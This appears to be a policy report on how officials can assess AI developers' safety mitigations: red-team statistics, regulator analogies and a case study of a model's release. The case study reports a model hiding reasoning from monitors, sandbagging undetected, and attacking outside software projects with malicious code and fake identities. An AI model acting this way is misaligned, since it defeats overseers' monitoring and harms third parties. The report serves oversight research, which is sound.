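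A laboratory test can at least show that a mitigation fails. Replication by an independent team helps protect against mistakes and wishful thinking in the original test, if the team does more than rerun the original prompts. If it reuses the same prompts and grading program, it will probably repeat the same errors.

Results from deployment show how a mitigation performs in real use, but they include only the failures that the company notices. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 from Hugging Face, so a count of known incidents made the day before it found out would have left the attack out. A company can get better evidence by having people check a random sample of the exchanges that its filter allowed. It can also switch on a new filter for a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with the rest, an approach that several of Uuk's respondents recommended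 for models in active use.

A careful laboratory test can be worth more than vague evidence from a higher rung, such as a company's claim that it has "seen no misuse since launch". For the most serious harms, nobody should wait for failures in deployment to show whether a mitigation works, so officials will have to rely on tests and understand their limits.

### What 300 blocked attempts can prove

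Suppose the filter lets through a fraction *p* of all attempts. The probability that it blocks 300 independent attempts in a row is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A filter that lets through 1% of attempts therefore still has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300.

Statisticians commonly use the 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate above which a perfect score would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers harm. For *n* attempts without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.99% when *n* is 300. Dividing three by *n* gives almost the same answer and is easy to do mentally.

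The true failure rate may be much lower than 1%, or even zero, but the test has not ruled out 1%. At that rate, 10,000 out of a million attempts would succeed.

| Attempts, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Successes this still allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

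The bound falls only in proportion to the size of the test, which is a problem for rare harms. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, noted that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Most of those queries are harmless, but if only one in a thousand were hostile, a billion queries would include a million hostile ones.

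Carter and Woolson warned against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Tests of filters also depend on how well harm is detected, since a person or a program has to judge whether each reply was harmful. If this grader recognises only half of the harmful replies, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies after 300 clean results is about 2% instead of 1%.

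The official also needs to know what the developer counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and attempts.

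### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the filter will face in use. Test sets often break the first assumption because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates. Suppose the 300 prompts consist of 12 families of 25, and the results within a family are slightly correlated, at 0.1. Under a standard correction that Kaur describes, the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper bound rises from 1% to more than 3%.

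The second assumption fails when real attackers differ from the testers. If attackers use an approach that no tester tried, the 300 results put no upper limit on its success rate. Kaur compared two public test sets against about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows the tests do not represent ordinary use. They might still represent attackers well, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

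The formula also doesn't account for attackers learning. It treats the 300th attempt as no more likely to succeed than the first, but a person who has watched 299 attempts fail may have worked out what the filter looks for. Once an attack works, others can copy it. A failure rate that averages 1% might therefore stay near zero for weeks, jump to nearly 100% for everyone who has the new attack, and fall again when the developer fixes the flaw.

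Kaur's solution is to count a whole campaign as one trial when an expert adapts each attempt to the last. If ten experts work separately and all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 26%, so about a quarter of such campaigns could still succeed, even though the ten failed ones might have taken months of skilled work.

But a failed campaign can be strong evidence that a safeguard works if the team would probably have beaten a weak one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team succeeds against 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. When this team fails, the odds that the safeguard is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of strong safeguards, its failure reduces those odds by a factor of only 1.5, because it fails against weak and strong safeguards at similar rates. An official can therefore ask a developer to have its red team also attack a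 system with known weaknesses. If the team cannot break that system either, its failure against the new filter is only weak evidence that the filter works.

### AISI's guidance on evaluating safeguards

AISI published guidance for developers in February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers, and under what assumptions. A rule that "users may not attack power companies with this model" would become a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.
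2. List the safeguards planned for the deployed system, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, such as red-teaming results or tests on existing data, and have third parties either collect the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

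An official can use the same steps to find what a developer has left out. For example, if a developer reports red-teaming results without stating a requirement, readers cannot tell whether the results are good enough. The guidance does not cover protection against model theft, and it leaves developers to decide how much evidence is enough.

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which discusses what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. Its researchers proposed an answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a worked example about an imaginary developer that they wrote with outside researchers.

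In the example, specialists write a set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer fulfils and how long it takes. Banning accounts would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer leaves them active during the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamers' totals.

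The developer then estimates how long a novice would need to cause serious harm without the AI system, with an unprotected version, and with the protected one. Suppose the unprotected version would save a novice 200 hours. If getting past the safeguards takes 20 hours, most of that benefit remains, but if it takes 300, the novice would be faster without the system. From these times and an estimate of how long novices are willing to spend, the developer calculates how much risk the protected system adds and checks that it stays below a threshold set in advance.

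This method turns a red-team result into something a decision-maker can use, but the final number depends on several things the test does not measure. Some of its inputs are experts' judgements, so part of a seemingly precise estimate comes from the bottom rung of the ladder. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the red-teamers are more competent on average than the attackers, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The estimate would not cover the risk from a well-funded criminal group.

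### How safeguards have held up in AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrated progress in its December 2025 report by comparing two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in each that obtained answers to requests about biological misuse. This took them ten minutes on the older system, because a publicly known flaw was enough, and more than seven hours on the newer one, which required a new attack. The British government publicised this difference as a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI expected that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

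The figure is encouraging, but it compares only two systems, which AISI did not name, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. AISI also found large differences between systems released at about the same time. Basic attacks that anyone could find worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to break. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect how much effort each developer put into defence, rather than six months of progress across the industry.

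Protection also varied by type of request within a single system. Experts generally needed much less time to find jailbreaks for malicious requests outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer that reports only its best-protected category therefore gives a misleading picture of the whole product. Experts also got past the safeguards of open-weight systems much faster than those of well-defended hosted ones.

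More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a standard test of capability, using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them. Officials should therefore not treat a model's general capability as evidence that it is hard to misuse.

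AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI still considered strong safeguards worthwhile because they delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get. Defenders can use that time, for example, to fix flaws in critical software.

### How evidence goes out of date

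These findings cover models released up to October 2025 and may not apply to newer ones. An unchanged safeguard can weaken when the developer replaces the model behind it. AISI pointed out that a stronger model may be easier to attack if the program monitoring it cannot understand everything the model can.

Evidence can also go out of date without any change to the product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives two examples of how: new software for building AI agents, which may let users get more out of a model, and new methods of getting around safeguards. The number of people looking for weaknesses also tends to grow after release. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer therefore keeps its red team working throughout deployment, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and commits to correcting any rise in risk within a month, before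 the risk crosses the threshold. They chose a month arbitrarily, and a real developer would have to show that it could act that quickly.

Repeating a full evaluation after every update would be too expensive for an agency. It could instead ask the developer what has changed since the last test, including the model, the filter, the tools the model can use and the customers who have access. It could then rerun the attacks that worked before. If one still works, the developer has not fixed that flaw. If they all fail, that shows only that the old flaws are closed, so the agency should also give new attackers a fixed number of hours to look for others.

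### Models that recognise tests

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. A model that can tell the two apart might follow its rules only when it detects a test. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly to seem less capable than it is. A developer might then release it without safeguards it needs.

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but that it had not caught any model doing so unprompted during its tests. On small models, tools that examine a model's internal activity detected sandbagging well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's output and written reasoning did worse as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task, perhaps because honest mistakes are hard to distinguish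 from deliberate ones.

The problem had become more pressing by November 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra recognised AISI's tests in 85% of runs. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but its good behaviour becomes less informative. Suppose such a model breaks no rules in 300 runs and recognises the test in 255 of them. It apparently believed the situation was real in only the other 45, which give an upper bound of 6.4% on its rate of rule-breaking, instead of the 1% that all 300 would give. Even 6.4% may be too low, because the model could have recognised some of the 45 without showing it.

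Running more tests of the same kind may not help. Kaur argues that if the model follows one strategy whenever it suspects a test, a thousand runs mostly reveal that one strategy. This weakness affects evidence about alignment most, because testers are then trying to measure the model's own choices. It probably matters less for a simple filter that runs separately from the model, since the filter can block a reply whether or not the model cooperates.

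Testers can make tests more realistic and compare how a model behaves when it seems to recognise a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. If it breaks rules more often when it seems unaware, the overall pass rate overstates how well it follows them. Developers can also examine samples of real use, where there is no test to recognise, but an outside agency will usually need the developer's cooperation to see them.

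## Why doing research might help an agency understand developers

An official who knows that a filter works still does not know whether the developer chose well. The company may have considered a slower filter that blocks more, or a month's delay to the release, and turned both down. System cards seldom mention such options. Some people think an agency would find it easier to work out what they were if its own staff had built filters. Their argument has four steps:

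1. Developers know more than agencies about what mitigations cost and how they fail.
2. Developers gain much of this knowledge by practice and never write it down.
3. People who have built mitigations gain some of the same knowledge, so they can see which options a developer had and which it passed over.
4. An agency that does its own research on mitigations will therefore judge developers' safety decisions better.

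Suppose a developer says it uses a small model to check its main model's code because a larger one would be too slow. An official who has only read about such monitors might accept that, but a researcher who has built one might know that the larger model could check a random tenth of the code overnight without delaying anybody, and would ask why the company doesn't do this.

Developers clearly know more than an agency does about costs, since they pay for the computing and hear from annoyed customers. The gap in knowledge is smaller for failures. OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that work with the British and American institutes helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, according to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New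 American Security, a Washington think tank.

It is harder to tell how much of this knowledge is unwritten. A capable team could test this by trying to rebuild a mitigation from the published paper and recording everything it had to ask the inventors. The answers would also show how much the inventors had written down but kept private. The distinction matters because a legal duty to disclose would give an agency the private documents more cheaply than a research programme would, but would not give it what engineers know only from experience.

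An agency could test directly whether people who have built mitigations notice options that others miss. It would give the file on a past decision to two groups of equally able reviewers, one that had built that kind of mitigation and one that had not, and compare the options each group listed with the developer's internal record. The test would be cheap, but a developer would have to supply the record. The results might also show that reviewers who have built mitigations favour the methods they know.

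The conclusion needs the most evidence. Supporting it would require showing that doing research improved an agency's judgements more than spending the same money another way would have. The researchers would also have to take part in those judgements, because a team that publishes good papers but never sees a developer's file will not help the officials who do.

### Technical staff and mitigation research

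Most published arguments for expertise in government support hiring technical staff, which is a broader aim than mitigation research. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of AI research. They found that governments were writing rules that relied on tools nobody had yet built, such as reliable evaluations for many kinds of risk. They argued that governments need technical experts to set priorities, turn them into concrete requirements and enforce those requirements. An expert could do all of this without building a safeguard. Reuel and colleagues also called for more research, but addressed that call to the research community. They acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments were.

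Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued for a permanent American testing agency staffed by well-paid, nonpartisan experts. The agency would assess what new models can do and how well developers have reduced specific risks. The article cites NIST's facial recognition testing as a precedent. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by accuracy across sex, age and racial background.

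This precedent suggests that people can judge a technology without having built it. A tester can count a facial recognition system's mistakes without knowing how to design such a system. An agency needs less of a builder's knowledge when it can measure performance this directly. Safeguards are harder to measure because attackers adapt to them, and even a perfect measurement would not show which alternatives the developer rejected.

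Egan and colleagues came closest to arguing for mitigation research. They wanted the government to make CAISI its hub of technical expertise and give it $59.2 million a year, several times its budget. They noted that CAISI was to work with two federal research funders on understanding models' inner workings, AI control and resistance to attack. They expected this work to strengthen CAISI's expertise, which is the argument in the four steps, but they did not test it.

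The case for hiring technical staff is strong, and few people in this debate dispute it. The case for having them do mitigation research depends on whether people who build safeguards learn things that equally able evaluators do not. Evaluators who attack filters learn a lot about how filters fail. They have less reason to learn what makes a filter usable, such as how many harmless requests it can block before customers complain, or how much accuracy the team gave up for speed. Experience building safeguards would therefore probably help most in judging a developer's claims about their practical drawbacks.

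### Absorptive capacity

The best-known theory of how research helps an organisation learn comes from the study of business. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the title phrase for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first programming language. In their view, a firm's research produces findings and also makes its staff better at understanding findings from elsewhere. This would explain why some companies pay for basic research even though competitors can read most of the results.

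Cohen and Levinthal tested their idea indirectly, without measuring absorptive capacity itself. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it when useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Their data covered research spending as a percentage of sales from 1975 to 1977 for 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms. They combined this with a survey in which managers of research laboratories rated how relevant eleven sciences were to progress in their industry. They assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for firms to absorb than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic scientists do not aim their work at firms' needs.

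The results mostly fitted the theory. In one estimate, when managers rated a basic science one point higher on a seven-point scale, research spending was higher by about 0.19% of sales. For an applied science, it was lower by 0.08% of sales. Computer science counted as applied, but its result resembled those of some basic sciences, perhaps because the field was moving so fast that firms needed more research to keep up.

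The study therefore shows that firms spent on research as if it helped them learn, but not that firms that did more research understood outside work better. Industries that depend on basic science may also have spent more for another reason, such as better prospects of a valuable invention.

Applying the theory to a public agency requires further assumptions. The psychology behind it concerns individuals, so it should hold for officials as much as for engineers. But a firm that learns nothing useful from its research may eventually lose sales, and an agency has no sales to lose. Firms in the theory also learn from knowledge that leaks out of their competitors. An AI developer can keep its knowledge from an agency, and expertise won't help the agency interpret documents it never receives.

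Part of the theory counts against in-house research. Cohen and Levinthal stressed that much important knowledge is specific to one firm and that people acquire it only by working there. A government researcher could build an excellent filter without learning what it is like to run one on a billion requests a day for customers who expect fast responses. On this reasoning, a developer's former employees are best able to understand its decisions.

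The theory does support starting early. Cohen and Levinthal described "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer recognises the signs that it should start again, while catching up becomes more expensive. An agency with no mitigation researchers could likewise fail to notice that it needed some.

They also warned against relying on a few specialists to bring in outside knowledge, because colleagues need enough background to understand what the specialists tell them. If an agency's lawyers and policy staff cannot understand its researchers, the agency loses most of the benefit. A team whose members all share the same specialised knowledge can also become too inward-looking and may dismiss good ideas from outside.

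### Nuclear power, medicines and aviation

Regulators in older industries have had decades to find out whether their own research helps. The clearest case is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress created its research office in 1974, in the same law that created the commission, to give it "an independent capability" for analysing safety information, according to the NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2001). The NRC says the office once had about 260 staff and close to $70 million.

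Congress also gave the commission a task that resembles mitigation research. A 1977 amendment (42 U.S.C. § 5845) requires it to draw up a long-term plan for projects to develop "new or improved safety systems" for nuclear power plants. This is a precedent for letting a regulator work on safety measures as well as check them, although the planning requirement is not evidence that the projects were carried out or that they helped.

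Much of the office's work is "confirmatory research", in which staff run experiments or build models to check a company's safety analysis. *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization* (West, Thomas and Iyengar, 2014) gives an example from pressurised water reactors. If a pipe breaks in one of these reactors, pumps recirculate the water that collects in a pit called a sump, and debris can clog the sump's screens. The office first ran small studies to see whether chemical reactions might make the clogging worse. The results were worrying enough for the NRC and the industry to investigate together. The NRC then ran a larger programme of its own and used the results to identify further problems for companies to research.

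In this case, research changed what the regulator asked of companies, and supporters of government research on AI hope for the same benefit. But West and colleagues worked in the office they describe, and nobody can say what the NRC would have asked for without that office's research. The office also relied on national laboratories and commercial contractors for part of its research, and the NRC could require companies to do more of their own. The example therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from in-house researchers rather than from outside researchers or the NRC's legal power.

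In 2000 and 2001 the NRC asked 17 experts from Congress, industry, universities and elsewhere about the office's future. Most of them wanted it to hire more experienced specialists, because departures and budget cuts had steadily reduced its expertise in some areas. They also discussed at length whether the NRC could decide independently while using other people's data, and agreed only that it had to find a solution. The experts gave their individual opinions and did not try to reach a consensus.

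The same question came up again in October 2026, when the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies applying for reactor licences reuse test data from military and Energy Department projects. The NRC said it would still review every application independently, but critics feared the rule could bypass civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The agency may also have fewer people able to question the data. One of its commissioners told senators in May that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59, FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported. Many of those who left were senior specialists.

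Researchers could compare the quality of the NRC's reviews before and after these losses, but any decline could have several causes, because the staff left while the agency was also changing its rules and trying to issue licences faster. It may also become harder to tell how good the NRC's research is. A rule published in November 2026 would end an outside committee's three-yearly reviews of the NRC's reactor safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

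The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has its own laboratories. In 2019 an online pharmacy reported extremely high levels of NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in the heartburn drug ranitidine. FDA scientists found that the pharmacy's test heated the samples and that the heat produced NDMA. They found much lower levels when they used a method without this flaw. Further tests showed that NDMA built up in the drug during storage, and in 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw ranitidine.

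An agency without chemists might have believed the first alarming numbers, or dismissed the whole problem once it heard the test was faulty. But a good contract laboratory could perhaps have found the same flaw, and an outsider, not the FDA, raised the alarm. The episode shows that laboratory skill helps an agency judge evidence, in this case measurements of a chemical, which is different from judging why a company preferred one safeguard to another.

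The best-known example of a regulator that understood too little is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft's MCAS flight-control software, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Reuel and colleagues, drawing on press reports and a congressional investigation, wrote that FAA engineers had not fully understood the risks of MCAS. The software then received less scrutiny because it was mistakenly rated low-risk.

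An engineer who had built similar software might well have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. But the congressional investigators also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. Reuel and colleagues also mention limited resources and pressure from the industry. The FAA already had a large research centre in New Jersey, which did not prevent the failure. The accidents are good evidence that a regulator needs informed staff who stay involved in important decisions, but weak evidence that those staff need to be researchers.

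All of these regulators can withhold approval from a product or order changes to it, but the British and American AI institutes cannot. Better understanding might be worth less to an institute that can only advise, or it might be worth more, because such an institute depends on persuading developers, and their engineers are more likely to listen to someone who knows the work.

### Other ways to gain the same understanding

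The most direct alternative is to hire people who have worked for developers. A former member of a company's safeguards team may know that the company tried a stricter filter and dropped it after complaints, which a government researcher could only guess. She may have to keep this confidential, but she will still know what to ask other companies. Apart from the conflicts of interest such hires can bring, the main obstacle is pay. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid job in NIST's budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team.

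Her knowledge will also go out of date. If half of the practical details change each year, only a quarter of what she knew will still be current after two years. Cohen and Levinthal cited evidence that organisations take a long time to integrate new technical staff, so a recruit's knowledge of the industry may be at its best when she still knows little about the agency. Doing research could keep her knowledge current for longer, which is a reason to combine the two approaches. In-house researchers can leave too. The NRC has had trouble keeping staff while the nuclear industry competes for them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*.

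Secondments, in which someone works temporarily for another organisation, avoid part of the pay problem. An official who spends a year on a developer's safeguards team will see which proposals it rejects and why, and the agency can send someone else when her knowledge goes out of date. The stay probably has to be fairly long. Cohen and Levinthal described Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing for several years, and concluded that superficial experience of another field is not enough. A secondment also requires the developer's consent, which a company with something to hide is unlikely to give.

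An agency can also pay outside experts, who may have worked with several developers and can start quickly. For a single decision, a good consultant may be more useful than a new research team. But the agency loses much of what she learns when she leaves, and it needs some expertise of its own to choose her and judge her advice. Outside experts may also be scarce. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that few independent organisations were equipped to assess AI risks.

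Some contractors work with a government for long enough to avoid part of this problem. Egan and colleagues recommended using federally funded research and development centres (the US has 44), which are independent institutions with long-term government contracts and access to sensitive data. But they thought these centres should complement expertise inside government, partly because so much national security work is classified.

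Mandatory disclosure is the strongest alternative to in-house research. A law could require developers to report which mitigations they considered, what each would have cost, how it performed in tests and why they rejected it. Officials would not need to infer this from their own experience. The information would also stay current if developers had to update it with every major release, whereas an agency's researchers might spend a year studying a method that companies had already abandoned.

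The US has imposed a narrower duty of this kind on developers. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required them to report on their most powerful models, including their safety measures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Egan and colleagues advised the government to prepare a new plan for mandatory reporting and testing in case voluntary cooperation proves inadequate.

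Disclosure has limits, because engineers cannot easily write down everything they have learned from practice, and a company can describe an option it rejected in a way that makes the rejection look inevitable. If a company reports that a stricter filter would have doubled response times, an agency's researchers could check whether a competent team could have made that filter faster by trying to build one. They could also help draft the reporting rules, since people who have run a monitor will think to ask how many of its alerts nobody read.

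## How to examine a developer's safety decision

To judge whether a developer was right to release a model, an official has to work out, from whatever the developer has disclosed, how it weighed the remaining risk against the drawbacks of reducing that risk.

### Five steps

1. State the decision and the risk it accepts. "The company released the model" is too vague to examine. It is better to write "the company let anyone use the model, with a filter against attacks on power companies and an exemption for vetted customers, and accepted that some attackers would get past both". A reader of public documents can usually write the first half of such a sentence. The second half tends to be a guess, because companies seldom state how much risk they accepted, and confirming it takes access to their internal discussions.

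2. List the mitigations the decision relies on. Anyone can compile a list from a system card. It is harder to tell which measures matter most. One test is to imagine removing each measure and ask whether the company would still have released the model. Answering that takes some experience of how safeguards fail together, or a look at the company's internal argument.

3. Trace each mitigation to its evidence. A careful reader can find the relevant test, place it on the ladder of evidence and note any measure with no test behind it. A research team that can use the model could also repeat the test. Only someone with access to the company's records can check the raw results.

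4. Ask which alternatives were available and what they would have cost. Public documents help least here. A reader can look for options that other companies use, or that the same company uses for other customers. People who have built similar measures can estimate what each option would have cost in money, delay and refused requests. What the company actually considered is in its own files.

5. Name the finding that would reverse the decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which developers would halt development or deployment if their mitigations proved insufficient. A reader can look up such conditions and see whether anyone could measure them. If not, the official can write a measurable one, though it takes research experience to choose a threshold that a feasible test could detect. It is best to do this before new results arrive, when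 nobody yet knows which threshold would be convenient.

### An invented example of a filter

Experience of building safeguards should help most with the fourth step. In an example with invented numbers, a developer receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. This produces 990 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, and misses ten harmful requests. Although the filter classifies about 99.9% of all requests correctly, only about one alert in 100 is real.

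If the filter blocks everything it flags, 100,000 harmless requests fail every day. If staff first spend three minutes checking each alert, the developer needs more than 600 full-time reviewers. The developer will be tempted to loosen the filter. Suppose a looser setting catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless ones.

| Invented arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Harmful requests missed |
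|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 990 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Loosened filter | 900 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Original filter with a second check | 940 | 1,000 | 60 |

Loosening the filter stops it from blocking 90,000 harmless requests a day but lets through 90 more harmful ones. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a missed request can lead to. If one in 10,000 missed requests results in a successful attack, the original filter allows an attack about every 1,000 days and the loosened one about every 100 days. A company might defend the change if the attacks deface websites, but could hardly defend it if they cut off a city's electricity.

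An official who reads that the company "adjusted the filter to reduce disruption" sees a choice between two settings. An agency that had built such a filter would probably ask about the arrangement in the last row, where a slower, more accurate model checks only the requests that the first filter flags. In the example, the second model confirms 95% of the harmful requests it checks and clears 99% of the harmless ones. This arrangement does better than the loosened filter on both counts, and the slower model reads only about one request in 1,000. If the developer never tried it, the official should find out why.

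The same agency would distrust some of these figures. The harmless requests that reach the second model already look dangerous, so it may clear fewer of them than a test on ordinary requests would suggest. The agency would also ask whose requests cause the false alerts. If half come from security firms, exempting vetted firms would halve the number of false alerts without loosening the filter for anyone else. The agency would also ask how the developer knows that only ten harmful requests get through. A random sample of 100,000 allowed requests would have about a 1% chance of containing even one of them. Examining requests that scored just below the filter's cut-off would be more productive, because misses are likely to cluster there.

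### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had warned that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its safety framework requires the strongest safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, confirmed the "critical" rating.

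A model is Critical under the framework if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's staff had Astra attack a web browser without guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and after 12 more hours it had adapted the attack to the official release.

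Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in real products, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore depends a good deal on OpenAI's own tests, on products it did not name. Relying on the developer's tests matters less here than it would for a reassuring result, because a rating that is too high leads to more caution.

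#### The decision and its mitigations

OpenAI decided to offer Astra to the public while restricting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and later to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The remaining risk is that criminals might get help from Astra with an attack, or that Astra might attack something without being asked. OpenAI did not publish a probability for either.

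OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes many protections, of which these five seem to matter most. The model used for comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, is Astra's predecessor.

| Mitigation | Published evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, and Sol 59% | The prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra |
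| Misuse filters | Four private red teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI did not state how long they had, and its own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed |
| Limited access | Astra completed 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue | OpenAI gave no figure for how often vetting admits an impostor |
| Alignment training | Astra never attacked planted targets, which Sol attacked in 55% of runs | Astra may have recognised some tests |
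| Monitoring of Astra's own conduct | A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every attack that OpenAI told Astra to make on a planted target | The deployed monitor works alongside Astra, so harm can occur before it steps in |

The evidence on misuse is fairly strong by the standards of published system cards, because OpenAI let outside attackers see which safeguard had blocked them and adjust their approach. The case for trusting Astra's own behavior is weaker.

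#### Why the monitoring result matters

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. In one test described in the system card, researchers told models to write their reasoning under an odd constraint, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with this much control over its written reasoning may also be able to keep incriminating material out of it.

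OpenAI then told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

The developer released Astra anyway, on the grounds that Astra had broken restrictions less often than Sol and that the evasion appeared mostly when researchers asked for it. In one experiment, however, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed attacks that it had otherwise caught every time.

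The first point also has a weakness. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. But OpenAI judged misconduct by reading the models' reasoning, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The results on planted targets avoid this weakness because they are counts of attacks, though the model might have behaved well there because the setup looked like a test.

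On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's caveats about its alignment tests, adding a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Agencies should therefore keep dated copies of system cards so they can tell what a company had acknowledged when it made its decision.

#### What AISI found before the release

AISI gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside the challenge. For example, it wrote malicious code as a contribution to one project and invented identities to deceive the developers. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

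Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the targets were fake, and AISI could not tell how far it was acting on a belief that they were. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

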